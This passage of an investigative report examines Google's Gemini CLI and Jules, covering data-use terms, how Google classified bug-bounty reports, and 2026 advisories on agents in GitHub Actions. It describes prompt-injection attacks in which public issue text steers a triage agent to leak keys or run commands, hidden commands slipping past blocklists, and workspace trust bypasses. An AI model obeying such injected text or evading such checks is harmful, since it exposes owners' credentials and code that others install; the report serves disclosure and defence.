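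Google may have been using one name for two sets of data. The program sends the technical measurements described on the settings page, while the service behind it receives prompts in order to answer them. The `/privacy` question supports this reading, because Google would not have needed it if the settings file already stopped all optional collection. A cautious user with a personal account had reason to use both controls.

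The setting was least useful for people with unpaid API keys. Google wrote that if they turned the setting off, Google would use their data as described in the API terms, which allow training and human review. Under that wording, turning the setting off would have stopped the technical measurements but not the training.

### One private file sent by each route

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository file that contains a shop's pricing rules, and the agent reads the whole file. The table shows what Google's documents allow under default settings, based on the 2026 terms for API keys and the 2025 terms for the free personal account and the business routes.

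| Route | May Google train on the file? | May reviewers read it? | How to prevent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, free personal account (ended June 2026) | Yes | Yes | Answer "No" under `/privacy` |
| Gemini CLI, AI Pro or Ultra account (ended June 2026) | No direct answer | No direct answer | Unclear |
| Gemini CLI, unpaid API key, most countries | Yes | Yes | Use a key from a project with billing |
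| Gemini CLI, unpaid API key, EEA, Switzerland or UK | No | Not to improve products | Nothing needed |
| Gemini CLI, paid API key | No | Not to improve products | Nothing needed |
| Gemini CLI, Standard or Enterprise licence | No | Google says it does not collect the file | Nothing needed |
| Gemini CLI, Vertex AI | No | Google says it does not collect the file | Nothing needed |
| Jules, private repository | No | Not covered in the FAQ | Nothing needed |

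If the repository were public, only the Jules row would change, because Google might then train on the file.

Google does not train on Gemini CLI code from developers with an Enterprise licence, but it may train on code from developers who sign in with a personal account.

### How the terms changed

At launch, Google's README linked to the terms of three services and left users to work out which one applied. One participant in the Hacker News discussion wrote, "As a lawyer, I'm confused." Google then created a page that sorted the terms by sign-in method and linked to it from the sign-in screen, in a change titled *Add tos and privacy links docs for clarity*. Another change, *Update docs and add faq section*, added yes-or-no answers about training. Both changes are undated, but fhinkel presented the page in the same discussion as a response to the complaints, so Google made them quickly.

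The first FAQ answered "Yes" for personal accounts without explaining that users could opt out. It also listed "related code" among the things Google collected, but its description of the opt-out mentioned only prompts and answers. *Update Terms of Service and Privacy Notice for clarity* reorganised the page without fixing either problem. Google fixed both in a later 2025 version, which said the FAQ answers applied "by default (if you have not opted out)" and included code in the opt-out.

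By 2026, Google had removed the FAQ and kept the table of links. The page no longer included the claim that one setting controlled all optional data collection, or any statement of whether Google trained on users' code. Google also added a warning that users broke the rules, and could lose their accounts, if they used third-party software with Gemini CLI's Google login to directly access its services.

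Google ended the personal sign-in on 18 June 2026, including for Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to its *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. The terms that still matter to current Gemini CLI users are therefore the API terms, the cloud terms and the business licences. Jules's privacy notice matters for as long as Google runs the service or holds data from it. The notice for personal accounts is still relevant to former users, because if Google kept a copy for the full 18 months, reviewers could have access until December 2027 to code submitted on the last day.

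### How easily a user could find the answer

Jules users could easily find the answer about training because Google put it in one short FAQ entry. Answers about prompts, staff access or deletion were much harder to find. The change to the notice was also easy to miss, since the August 2025 changelog covers the new plans and features but not the revision.

Gemini CLI's data-use terms were hard to find in the first days. In *Gemini CLI free tier privacy policy*, a thread on Google's developer forum, toni_petrov described struggling to find any policy for the free version. The reply listed what Google collected, disclosed its use for training, and linked to the terms page, but did not mention that users could refuse.

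The FAQ was an improvement, and the later 2025 version was the best explanation Google gave. Readers who knew their sign-in method could learn from it in a few minutes whether their data was used for training. The opt-out was harder to understand, even for careful readers. In a Google forum discussion, one user made a table of sign-in methods, much like the one above, and marked the entries on code after an opt-out as "Not mentioned clearly". The first reply recommended the privacy documents that had prompted the question, and the second referred the user to GitHub.

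The `/privacy` command was better than any of these pages in that it put the notice and the choice in the same place, but users had to know that it existed. Google could have offered the choice during the first sign-in, when it already linked to the terms.

The terms for personal accounts have since become harder to check. Google's old link to the privacy notice now leads to its shutdown announcement, which explains how to move to Antigravity but does not mention the data Google had already collected. Former users who want to know what they agreed to must rely on copies such as the one 大栗 made.

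## How Google classified later reports on Gemini CLI, August 2025 to early 2026

Protecting developers' code from outsiders depends partly on the rules of Google's bug bounties and on how its reviewers apply them. Reviewers may accept a report as a security flaw, or class it as a known issue, which Google has already recorded, or as intended behaviour, meaning that the program did what its designers wanted. Reports in the last two classes normally earn nothing, but the difference between them matters to users. Google admits that a known issue is a problem and may be working on it, whereas it has no reason to change something it intended.

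### The rules that applied

Two sets of rules could apply to Gemini CLI in August 2025. One set governed Google's bounty program for reports of product abuse. Google (2023) added AI criteria to these rules in October 2023, and a March 2025 copy of the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained them. Google did not pay for issues it already knew about, or for harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible. It invited reports of any other flaw in an AI-powered tool if the flaw met Google's general standard.

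The other set of rules covered open-source software. In a copy from September 2025, Google accepted reports on the latest versions of programs in the public repositories of GitHub organisations it owned. The rules did not name Gemini CLI, but Google publishes it in one of these repositories. A flaw qualified if it substantially affected the confidentiality or integrity of users' data, and Google's examples included "bad defaults". Issues with negligible impact generally did not qualify.

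The reward panel could pay less for an attack that needed "unusual user interaction", so an attack that relied on the user's help could still qualify. The open-source rules had no category called intended behaviour and gave Google full discretion over whether to pay. Google typically paid $101 to $3,133.70 for product flaws in standard projects and up to $7,500 for those in the most sensitive ones. It paid nothing for reports on small experimental projects. It is unclear which of these groups Google put Gemini CLI in.

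In October 2025 Google opened a separate bug bounty for AI products. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that Google admitted the scope of its AI rewards had not always been clear. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue counted as AI-related if interaction with a generative AI system was an integral part of it. People reporting an issue had to verify it themselves and show a clear threat.

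SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer wants) were out of scope. But Infosecurity Magazine listed "rogue actions" and the theft of sensitive data among what qualified, and prompt injection is a common way to cause both. Google probably meant that it would pay for the harm a prompt injection caused, but not for the injection alone. A single panel would now review all rewards and pay the highest amount that either the abuse or the security rules allowed, so choosing the wrong category was less likely to reduce a reporter's reward.

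### The report of 13 August 2025

A researcher who publishes as xplo1t-sec reported on 13 August 2025 that a setting meant to block chosen commands failed to recognise some of them inside custom commands. (A custom command is a saved prompt that a user starts by typing its name.)

Google's panel rejected the report on 5 September as "intended behavior". It reasoned that users start custom commands themselves and should review them before installing them. The next day the researcher asked for a new decision, arguing that people often download projects that already contain custom commands, and that the approval prompt had concealed part of what would run, so even a careful user could not have reviewed it properly.

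Google sent the report back to the panel on 10 September. On 7 October, 55 days after the original report, Google accepted the flaw and paid a bounty. The researcher's timeline doesn't include a reason for the reversal, a severity rating or a fixed version. There seems to be no public advisory, since GitLab's May 2026 list has no entry for this flaw.

If the user had already approved the visible commands through an allow list, the hidden one would run with no prompt. This may have been the researcher's best argument, but by their own account, they left it out of the request for a new decision. The panel could have considered this case anyway, because under the open-source rules it judges a flaw by the most dangerous attack it can think of, including attacks the reporter missed.

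The rejection is also hard to reconcile with Google's July 2025 decision to raise Tracebit's report to severity S1, because that flaw also let a command run that the user had not knowingly approved.

### Reports from Cyera and Mindgard

*From Prompt to Exploit* (Tokarev, 2025), published on 17 November, describes two flaws in Gemini CLI that the security company Cyera reported to Google. Google accepted both through its bug bounty and fixed them, although one attack required access to the user's files and the other could begin with a prompt injection. Tokarev praised Google's "rapid response", but the post gives no reporting dates to check this against.

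In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* (February 2026), the AI security testing company Mindgard reported that once a user had trusted a folder, Gemini CLI applied later changes to the folder's settings without asking again. Google closed the report as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

| Report | Which safeguard failed | Dates | Google's published rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xplo1t-sec | The setting for blocking commands missed some of them | Reported 13 August 2025, rejected 5 September, accepted 7 October | None | Bounty paid, fixed version not published |
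| Cyera, issue 433939935 | The program did not check an input properly when installing an extension for a code editor | Published 17 November 2025 | None | Accepted and fixed |
| Cyera, issue 433939640 | The check on terminal commands let through some that it should have refused | Published 17 November 2025 | None | Accepted and fixed |
| Mindgard | Workspace trust did not ask again after a project's settings changed | Reported February 2026 | None | Closed as intended behaviour |

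The table omits reports that Google rejected and the researchers never wrote about, so it cannot show how often Google rejected reports.

### What the documents promised about blocked commands

Google has a good general argument for rejecting some of these reports. People who run a stranger's files accept some risk whatever tool they use, because a downloaded project can harm them without any AI, for example through a script that runs when they test the code. A coding agent cannot reliably tell which projects are malicious, and a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete because there are many ways to get the same effect.

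The documents support Google on one important point, that its warning about blocking commands was online before xplo1t-sec's report. Google added the option to block particular commands in a code change titled *feat: allow command-specific restrictions for ShellTool*. The same change introduced the warning that people could easily get around such a block, and advised listing the permitted commands instead. GitHub numbers changes in order, and this one is number 2605 in the project, while the feature that led xplo1t-sec to the flaw is number 4917.

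A user who had read that warning could hardly claim that Google had promised a dependable block. But according to xplo1t-sec, Google did not rely on the warning when it rejected the report. It argued instead that users should review custom commands before installing them. That argument is weaker because custom commands can arrive inside a project folder, so there may be no separate installation step to prompt a review. Workspace trust, which now stops an untrusted folder's custom commands from loading, was not yet on by default.

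Google's advice to list permitted commands did not fully address the reported problem either. According to xplo1t-sec, pre-approving harmless commands left users worse off, because the hidden command then ran without a prompt.

Other parts of the documentation also gave people reason to trust the blocking setting. In the same code change, Google gave an example entry that "will block" a file-deletion command, and put the warning in a separate note. Gemini CLI's guide for businesses still has an example headed "Prevent the use of the shell tool for removing files". Someone who copied the example without reading the note would reasonably think the agent could no longer delete files that way.

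Both sides therefore had some support in Google's documents, but the researcher's point about the approval prompt did not depend on those documents. Users can take responsibility for a command only if they can see it. Google's warning covered a list of blocked commands, but not the possibility that the prompt itself might be incomplete.

Google has since replaced the setting. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, a help page from 2026, recommends a rule that denies a tool and also hides it from the model. The page prominently warns that rules stored in a project folder currently have no effect.

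Google's page on terminal commands later gave users less warning about the blocking setting. In a copy from August 2026, Google marks the setting as deprecated but no longer warns that people can bypass it, and describes the checks as "designed to be secure and flexible". Further down, the page lists the setting again without mentioning that it is deprecated. The checks had improved by then, because the program examined each part of a combined command separately.

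### Google's clearer line for Antigravity

Google set clearer limits for Antigravity. Willison (2025) noted on 25 November that the product's bug bounty page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues, and Google would not pay for further reports of either.

ndevtk (2026), in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, quoted a line from the same page in which Google asked researchers to file a report if an agent ran code unasked after the user had turned automatic execution off. Google treated this behavior as a known issue only when automatic execution was on.

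Google seems to have followed this rule. The security company Pillar Security reported on 6 January 2026 that a prompt injection could get around Antigravity's strictest mode, according to CyberScoop. Google patched the flaw on 28 February, 53 days later, and paid a bounty.

The same test favours Google's October decision on xplo1t-sec's Gemini CLI report over its September one, because the users had deliberately turned on a restriction and it failed. The warning in the documentation makes this case less clear than Pillar's, since Google had given no such warning about Antigravity's strict mode. The users in Mindgard's report had not turned on any setting meant to trigger a new check after each change, so Google could close that report without contradicting the rule.

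### What a user agrees to when trusting a folder

Google and Mindgard disagree about whether a user who trusts a folder is trusting the location or its contents. Google's design supports both readings. The option to trust a parent folder makes sense only if trust applies to a location, but the dialog also lists what it found in the folder, which suggests that users are deciding about those particular items. Mindgard acknowledged that the dialog shows a project's MCP servers the first time, but objected that it does not show servers added or changed later.

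Google's strongest defence is that anyone who can change a shared project's settings can usually change its code too, and developers run that code every day. Trusting a project would then mean trusting the people who work on it. Mindgard sent Anthropic and OpenAI similar reports about their agents within the same two weeks, and neither company accepted that the reports described flaws. Anthropic replied that users who trust a project trust its future contents and are expected to rely on code review. OpenAI worried that repeated questions would tire people.

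Mindgard had reasonable answers. A reviewer may overlook a one-word change to a settings file, especially if they don't know that the file can start a program. A changed setting can also take effect as soon as the agent opens, before the developer has chosen to run any of the project's code. And an approval given in January also covers changes by a contractor who joins the project in July, which the dialog does not mention.

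OpenAI's concern about tired users applies much less here, because a project's settings seldom change. The concern is valid in general, and Anthropic's own figures on approval prompts support it. Mindgard estimated, without giving data, that most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. This is plausible for a project that is already set up.

Mindgard proposed that agents store a digital fingerprint of the settings when the user approves them, then show the differences and ask again if the fingerprint no longer matches. Other companies have adopted this kind of check. The code editor Cursor had a very similar flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-54136, CVSS score 7.2) and fixed it within 13 days. Microsoft's editor VS Code asks users to confirm an MCP server again when its configuration changes.

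Google's decision was therefore defensible under its own definition of trust, but asking users again after a change would have protected them with little added effort. In April 2026, Google treated automatic trust as a flaw, but only in headless mode, where nobody had approved the folder. Developers who use Gemini CLI on a shared project still have to check changes to the project's settings files themselves before they open the agent.

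## Gemini CLI in automated pipelines: the critical advisories of 2026

When a GitHub Action starts Gemini CLI automatically, nobody has the chance to look through the project's settings first, as the developers in Mindgard's report did. Google's most serious security advisory about the agent, from April 2026 with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, concerns this use. Two CVE numbers followed, in June and September.

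### An agent that strangers can start

A typical automated job is issue triage, the sorting of new bug reports. Someone opens an issue on GitHub, the Action starts Gemini CLI on a temporary machine, and the agent reads the issue and chooses labels for it. The job runs in headless mode, so nobody can answer an approval prompt. The repository's owner has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, either by setting an allow list or by approving everything with `--yolo`.

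An automated pipeline also takes less work to attack. The attack that Tracebit reported in 2025 required a developer to download a hostile project and ask the agent about it. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and its text goes straight to the agent.

The temporary machine holds none of the owner's personal files, but it often holds keys: one for the repository, one for the Gemini API and perhaps access to the owner's Google Cloud account. Google's tutorial *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* explains how a job gets into Google Cloud. GitHub issues the job a signed statement identifying its repository and workflow (the file that tells GitHub when to start a job and what to run), and Google Cloud checks the statement. This check identifies the job but can't detect whether a stranger's text is steering the agent inside it. If one of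 the keys allows changes to the code, an attacker steering the agent can alter a program that many other people install.

### What Google told users in 2025

Google created the repository for its run-gemini-cli Action on 11 July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, and announced the Action in August. TechTarget noted that Tracebit's findings on Gemini CLI, and failures in agents from Replit and Amazon, had already raised concerns about the security of such tools.

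Google's announcement, *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, has a section headed "Built with enterprise-grade security and control", which is more than the launch posts for Jules or Gemini CLI offered. Google recommended least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs, and suggested a separate identity for the agent. It promised that owners could use an allow list to "explicitly approve every shell command the agent can execute". The announcement did not mention prompt injection, or that strangers would write many of the issues the agent would read.

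The example workflows supplied with the Action show that Google's engineers had considered hostile text. Google's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security*, a record of changes from April 2026, preserves the older wording. One example instructed the model to treat the issues as "CONTEXT FOR ANALYSIS ONLY" and never as new instructions. It also withheld the GitHub key from the agent, with a comment that the job "runs on untrusted inputs". Withholding the key was a sound precaution, but the instruction was much weaker protection because a successful prompt injection gets the model to disregard its instructions. The same examples allowed several terminal commands, which Google later replaced with a built-in tool for reading files.

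The security company Aikido publicly reported the problem in the first week of December 2025. One affected repository was Google's own for Gemini CLI, where text in an issue could lead the triage agent to reveal the job's keys. Aikido's researcher Daelman tested this on a private copy of the repository with test keys, so no real keys leaked. Daelman wrote in *PromptPwnd* that Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. A BeyondMachines notice dated 6 December, also titled *PromptPwnd* (2025), advised owners to restrict what such agents could change and to treat all user input as potentially malicious. In CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Daelman called the Gemini flaw "not an isolated case", and Aikido counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with similar weaknesses.

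Daelman also compared who could start each company's agent. By default, the Actions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ignore anyone without write access to the repository, although an owner can turn that check off. Google's triage job ran for anybody who opened an issue. Google had little choice about this trigger, because a job that sorts the public's bug reports has to read them, but it left the allow list and the limits on keys as the only protection.

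### The advisory of 24 April 2026

Four months later, Pillar Security found that strangers could still steer the triage agent in the Gemini CLI repository. By then the job no longer passed its GitHub key to the agent directly, possibly as part of the December repair, but the key was still within the agent's reach. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, gave this timeline for Pillar:

- **16 April:** Pillar reports the flaw through Google's bug bounty for open-source software, after a test on another Google repository, Draco. Google acknowledges the report the same day and deletes the issues in which the test had exposed keys.
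- **17 April:** Pillar reports more affected Google repositories and traces the weak set-up to the Action's example templates and Best Practices page. Google switches the job off in several repositories.
- **20 April:** Pillar demonstrates that an attacker could have changed Gemini CLI's own code.
- **24 April:** Google publishes the advisory and the fixed versions.

Lisichkin wrote that Google patched the flaw two days after the report, but the timeline suggests that the emergency measure took one day and the repair took eight. Even eight days is far quicker than the 28 Google took to address Tracebit's report.

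Pillar sells protection for such jobs. Its 20 April demonstration used a copy of Google's workflow with looser instructions to the model, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could have manipulated the real job. The Draco test is stronger evidence because Google's own agent exposed real keys.

The 17 April finding reflects worst on Google's documentation, because following the documentation increased outside users' risk. Pillar found the same workflow in at least eight other Google repositories, and outsiders had also copied it from Google's published examples.

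#### What the advisory covered

Google combined two flaws under the identifier GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g:

- **Workspace trust:** In headless mode, Gemini CLI trusted every project folder automatically, so a stranger's configuration files could take effect and run code.
- **Allow list:** With `--yolo`, Gemini CLI ignored any limit on which terminal commands the agent could use, so a prompt injection could run others.

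The second flaw contradicts the launch post, because owners who had listed two or three harmless commands, as Google recommended, had in effect permitted every command. Google acknowledged in the advisory that it recommended a strict allow list for jobs that sort issues filed by the public, the same jobs in which the list had failed.

In the advisory, which the OSV database reprints, Google thanks Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found the trust flaw, and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar, who found the allow-list flaw. The score is 10.0 because an attack could come over the internet, needed no special skill, account rights or help from a victim, and could do serious damage beyond Gemini CLI itself.

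Google fixed the flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1, the preview version 0.40.0-preview.3 and version 0.1.22 of the Action, and listed every earlier version as affected. The Action installs the newest Gemini CLI by default, so many jobs received the fix automatically, but owners who had set a particular version had to change it by hand. devops-actions' *Run Gemini CLI* (2026) counted 1,197 repositories that used the Action at the time of the release. That figure includes repositories where only colleagues could start the jobs, so it better indicates how many owners needed to check their settings than how many were exposed.

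After the update, a headless job no longer applies a project's configuration files unless the owner has explicitly trusted the folder, and the allow list also counts under `--yolo`. Google warned that some jobs would stop loading their settings and that others might "fail silently". It gave owners two options:

1. If the job handles only trusted input, such as pull requests from known colleagues, set an environment variable that declares the folder trusted.
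2. If strangers can supply the input, first tighten the job according to Google's guidance, then set the same variable.

Both options end with the same line in the workflow file, and Gemini CLI can't check whether the owner tightened the workflow first. An owner whose job has just stopped working may well add the line without tightening anything. Approval prompts have the same weakness, but here the owner's one answer covers every future run.

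The advisory is the fullest notice Google published about Gemini CLI, and its admission about the allow list is plain. But Google called the old behaviour "potentially risky" and said the changes would "harden" the program, mild language for a flaw with the highest possible score. Google did not mention that its own repositories had been open to attack, or that its example workflows had spread the weak set-up. It also did not advise owners to replace keys that a job might have leaked, or explain how to look for signs of an attack.

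The Hacker News reported the following week that Novee had found the stranger's configuration took effect "before the agent's sandbox even initialized". Google had pointed to its sandboxes when it responded to Tracebit in July 2025, but turning the sandbox on would not have protected an owner against the trust flaw.

#### The guidance behind the advisory

The second option depends on a document that many owners would have been reading for the first time, Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance*. An unofficial copy from 28 April is one page long. In it, Google recommends giving the job's keys the fewest possible permissions, warns that even reduced permissions can be dangerous, and prefers jobs that a maintainer starts on purpose. For untrusted data, it recommends built-in tools that only list, read and search files.

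Google also rewrote its example workflows within four days of the advisory. Agents that could previously run terminal commands now had only the file-reading tool, and the examples for answering requests no longer left a GitHub key on the machine's disk. These changes address the cause Pillar had identified.

Google's change record shows that the first version of the guidance warned that older examples might use an "unsafe" tool and needed updating. Google deleted the warning when it corrected the examples, although people who had copied the old ones still needed it. The new examples also set the sandbox to "false", which presumably keeps it off, since `--yolo` normally turns it on. Google didn't explain this setting. The reason may be that the job's machine is temporary, but the documentation for ordinary users recommends sandboxing for untrusted code.

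### Is CVE-2026-12537 the April flaw?

CVE-2026-12537 covers the trust flaw in the April advisory but not the allow-list flaw. Google reserved the number on 17 June 2026 and published the record on 24 June, 61 days after the advisory. The record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), links to the advisory and gives the same fixed versions, 0.39.1 for Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 for the Action. (CI/CD is the practice of building, testing and releasing software automatically.) Its description covers only malicious configuration files in headless jobs. Google credited Meged and Devansh Batham, whom the advisory had not named, but left out Lisichkin.

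There is a small dispute over which flaw accounted for the 10.0 rating. Lisichkin attributed it to the allow-list flaw he had found. Google gave the two flaws a single score in April, then scored Meged's trust flaw alone at 10.0 in June, so that flaw was enough to reach the maximum by itself. The allow-list flaw might have been enough too, but Google never scored it separately.

Severity ratings of the trust flaw also differ. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw at 10.0 under CVSS version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3. The April advisory listed it at 10.0 under version 3.1. The lower score may come from a reviewer who assumed that an attacker needed some access to the machine, whereas Google assumed an automated job that reads strangers' files. Google's assumption is the right one for the owner of such a job.

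Tools that read GitHub's advisories could use the April identifier during the two months before the CVE number appeared, but many organisations track flaws by CVE number. The UAE Cyber Security Council's alert, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026), is dated 29 June, five days after the number appeared and 66 days after the advisory. An organisation that relied on it would have run a vulnerable version for more than nine weeks after the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had added an assessment to the record on 24 June, in which it reported no known exploitation but noted that attackers could automate the attack.

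The CVE record also covers preview versions less accurately than the advisory does. It lists only versions before 0.39.1 as affected. Version 0.40.0-preview.2 has a higher number but also contained the flaw, so software that relied only on the record would have treated it as safe. INCIBE's entry includes that preview version.

### Novee's talk and the three companies' replies

Meged first disclosed wider findings in late July 2026 and presented them at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August. According to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Meged tested the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own repositories with default settings, so the companies could not attribute the flaws to customer error. In each case, one part of the system marked something as safe and a later part relied on that mark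 for a more dangerous purpose.

| Company | Which safeguard failed | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Headless jobs trusted project folders automatically, and the agent could reach the job's keys | New versions with explicit trust, and an advisory with a score of 10.0 |
| Anthropic | The checks on which actions were harmless let dangerous ones through, three times in succession | A patch after each report, then new security features for Claude Code |
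| OpenAI | A second, more powerful stage of the job trusted files that the first stage had left behind | Separate, isolated jobs for the two stages |

Witts wrote that the companies had patched all the flaws. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* reported that OpenAI had issued no product update and that Codex users had to change their own workflows. Both can be true, because OpenAI could fix its own repository by splitting the job, while anyone who had built a similar job still had to split it themselves. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

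Google's reply was the most useful to customers because it changed the default for everybody and included a score, version numbers and instructions. Anthropic's defaults were already better, since outsiders could not normally start its agent, but three flaws in a row suggest that its checks on harmless commands were a weak safeguard. OpenAI left the most work to its users.

In replies to Mindgard in February, all three companies declined to ask people to agree again after a trusted project's settings changed. They did make changes for automated jobs, where no person had agreed to anything.

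According to the advisory, Google brought headless mode into line with the rules for interactive use and made the allow list work under `--yolo`. These changes are narrower than Witts's description of Google as having "redesigned the agent's entire trust model".

VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* describes an attack by the researcher Aonan Guan on GitHub jobs that run agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid a bounty, and none assigned a CVE number or issued an advisory. The source is a minor blog, but not issuing an advisory would be consistent with how Google handled the Tracebit and xplo1t-sec reports.

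Meged advised people who deploy these agents to "Read the defaults, not the documentation." This was good advice for Gemini CLI in 2025, when the documentation described its allow list as working. But it is hard for owners to follow, because this default was how the program behaved in one mode, and few people would have found it without testing.

### Pillar's second report

On 18 August, Pillar Security published another finding about the Action's connection to Google Cloud. In the launch post, Google had described this connection as "credential-less authentication" that was "drastically reducing the risk of credential compromise". "Credential-less" means that the owner doesn't store a permanent key on GitHub. The job still receives temporary credentials while it runs, and the agent works on the same machine.

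Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* reported that a set-up script Google recommended for the connection gave the job far more access than it needed. Together with the broken allow list, this would have let an outsider use a public issue to gain control over most of a Google Cloud project. Google replied that the project in Pillar's test was a dedicated "sandbox" for triage work, meaning a separate project with nothing valuable in it.

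The separation described in that reply is good practice and limits the harm to Google, but it doesn't address the concern about customers, because the excessive permission came from a script that Google offered to everybody. A customer who ran the script in a cloud project with real data had no such separation. Google has since corrected the script, but the correction does not withdraw permissions that an earlier version already granted, so those customers need to inspect their projects themselves. Neither of the 2026 CVE records mentions the problem.

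### CVE-2026-13745

Google reserved a second CVE number on 29 June 2026 and published the record on 10 September. It covers another failure of workspace trust, in which settings from an untrusted folder could take effect without the user's agreement. Google rewrote the record on 23 September, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-13745* (2026) keeps the record's history.

| | April advisory | CVE-2026-12537 | CVE-2026-13745 |
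|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 April | 24 June | 10 September, rewritten 23 September |
| Safeguard that failed | Workspace trust and allow list, in headless jobs | Workspace trust, in headless jobs | Workspace trust, when a person starts the program in a hostile folder |
| Score | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.2, then 7.7 |
| Fixed Gemini CLI version | 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3 | 0.39.1 | None named at first, then 0.39.1 |

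Google had therefore fixed this flaw in the April release and waited 139 days to publish a number for it. HOL, a company that tracks flaws in AI tools, also links the number to the April advisory. Google had tightened workspace trust again two days before publication, but that change was probably separate, since the record names the April version as the fix.

Google's April advisory stated that the impact was "limited to workflows using Gemini CLI in headless mode". The record as rewritten in September describes an attack outside that mode, in which the attacker tricks a person into starting Gemini CLI in an untrusted folder and bypasses the trust dialog, which appears only when somebody is present. A developer who used the program on a laptop and never in a GitHub job could reasonably have put off the update after reading the April advisory, and would have learned of the risk five months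 later.

The lower score fits the new description, which requires a victim to open a malicious folder. The first version assumed an attack that needed no action by the user. For 13 days before the correction, the public record had the wrong severity, no fixed version and no clear account of who was at risk.

The confusion spread to other databases. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-13745*, which software generated from the first version of the record, described Gemini CLI as a cloud service that Google fixes on its own servers. The record had apparently marked it as one. Readers might have concluded that they did not need to update the program on their own computers.

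OpenCVE's automatic summary of the rewritten record makes a more dangerous mistake by advising owners whose jobs process untrusted data to set the trust variable to "true", as though this were a protection. In the same record, Google says to set it if the data is fully trusted. An owner who followed OpenCVE's advice would have turned off the check that Google added in April without tightening anything first. Google is not responsible for other companies' summaries, but a variable that skips a safety check needs a plainer name than `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`.

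### Whether the help pages caught up

That variable appears under two names. It is `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the April advisory, the corrected example workflows and the September CVE record, but `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the trust guidance and the general help page on trusted folders. Both names may work, or one may work only through the Action, but Google does not explain the difference. Using the wrong name would be safe, because the folder would remain untrusted, but owners might spend hours working out why a job won't start.

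Google did update the general help page, which by August 2026 had a passage on headless use with a link to the trust guidance from the April release. According to the passage, Gemini CLI stops with an error if a headless job starts in an untrusted folder, whereas the advisory had described jobs that carried on without their project settings. Google may have made the program stricter in the meantime. Stopping with an error is the better design because the owner notices the problem.

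The page presents the variable and an equivalent command-line option as ways to "bypass" the check. It links to separate guidance for the distinction between trusted and untrusted input, so a reader who stops at the first solution will miss the advice on tightening the job.

The older error at the top of the page does more harm in automated pipelines than it did for interactive users. Google still describes folder trust there as "disabled by default", and the passage on headless use applies only "if the Folder Trust feature is enabled". Together, these statements suggest that an automated job has no trust check until its owner turns one on, as was the case before the April fix.

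## The retirement of both agents, May to November 2026

On 19 May 2026, at its I/O developer conference, Google announced that a new terminal agent called Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI stopped serving personal accounts on 18 June, which left most individual developers unable to use it. In August, Google's help page still described workspace trust as off by default.

According to 9to5Google's *Gemini CLI and Code Assist shut down for consumers this week*, Google said that developers now needed several agents that communicate and divide up the work, and that its terminal tools had to share a "unified backend" with everything else. It had therefore decided on "pouring our energy into a single product". Google did not retire Gemini CLI for lack of interest, since by its own figures, reported by Virtualization Review, the tool had millions of users, more than 100,000 stars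 on GitHub and more than 6,000 merged pull requests.

Google did not give security as a reason for the retirement. The announcement came 25 days after the advisory with the score of 10.0, but there is no evidence of a connection, and Google had already fixed the flaws in that advisory.

### Who kept access

| Way of using the service | After the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with a free personal account | Ended on 18 June 2026 |
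| Gemini CLI with an AI Pro or Ultra account | Ended on 18 June 2026 |
| Gemini CLI with a Standard or Enterprise licence | Unchanged |
| Gemini CLI with a paid API key | Still available |
| Gemini CLI with an unpaid API key | Not clearly covered |
| Gemini Code Assist for GitHub, consumer version | No new installations from 18 June, closed on 17 July |

Unpaid keys may have kept working after the cut-off. Google promised continued access only for paid keys, but it describes the cut-off in its shutdown notice as the end of the "Login with Google" option for three kinds of account, and an unpaid key is not one of them.

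The last row is a related service that reviews pull requests. 9to5Google gives two closing dates for it, 18 June in its summary and 17 July when it cites Google's support page. The support page is the better source, and its date is consistent with Virtualization Review's report that the service would stop answering requests in the weeks after 18 June.

### Whether security fixes continue

According to Virtualization Review, Google promised organisations with business licences access to the latest Gemini models and "other updates". These presumably include security fixes, but Google did not mention them or say how long it would provide them. For users with paid API keys, it promised only that Gemini CLI would remain accessible. The difference probably matters little in practice, because everyone downloads the same program, so a fix made for business customers also reaches other users who install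 the update.

Google kept working on the program's security after June. Its release notes list changes to the sandbox and to workspace trust in July and September, and it published both of the year's CVE records after the cut-off. However, both records concern flaws that Google had repaired in April, so they don't show how quickly it would now repair a new one.

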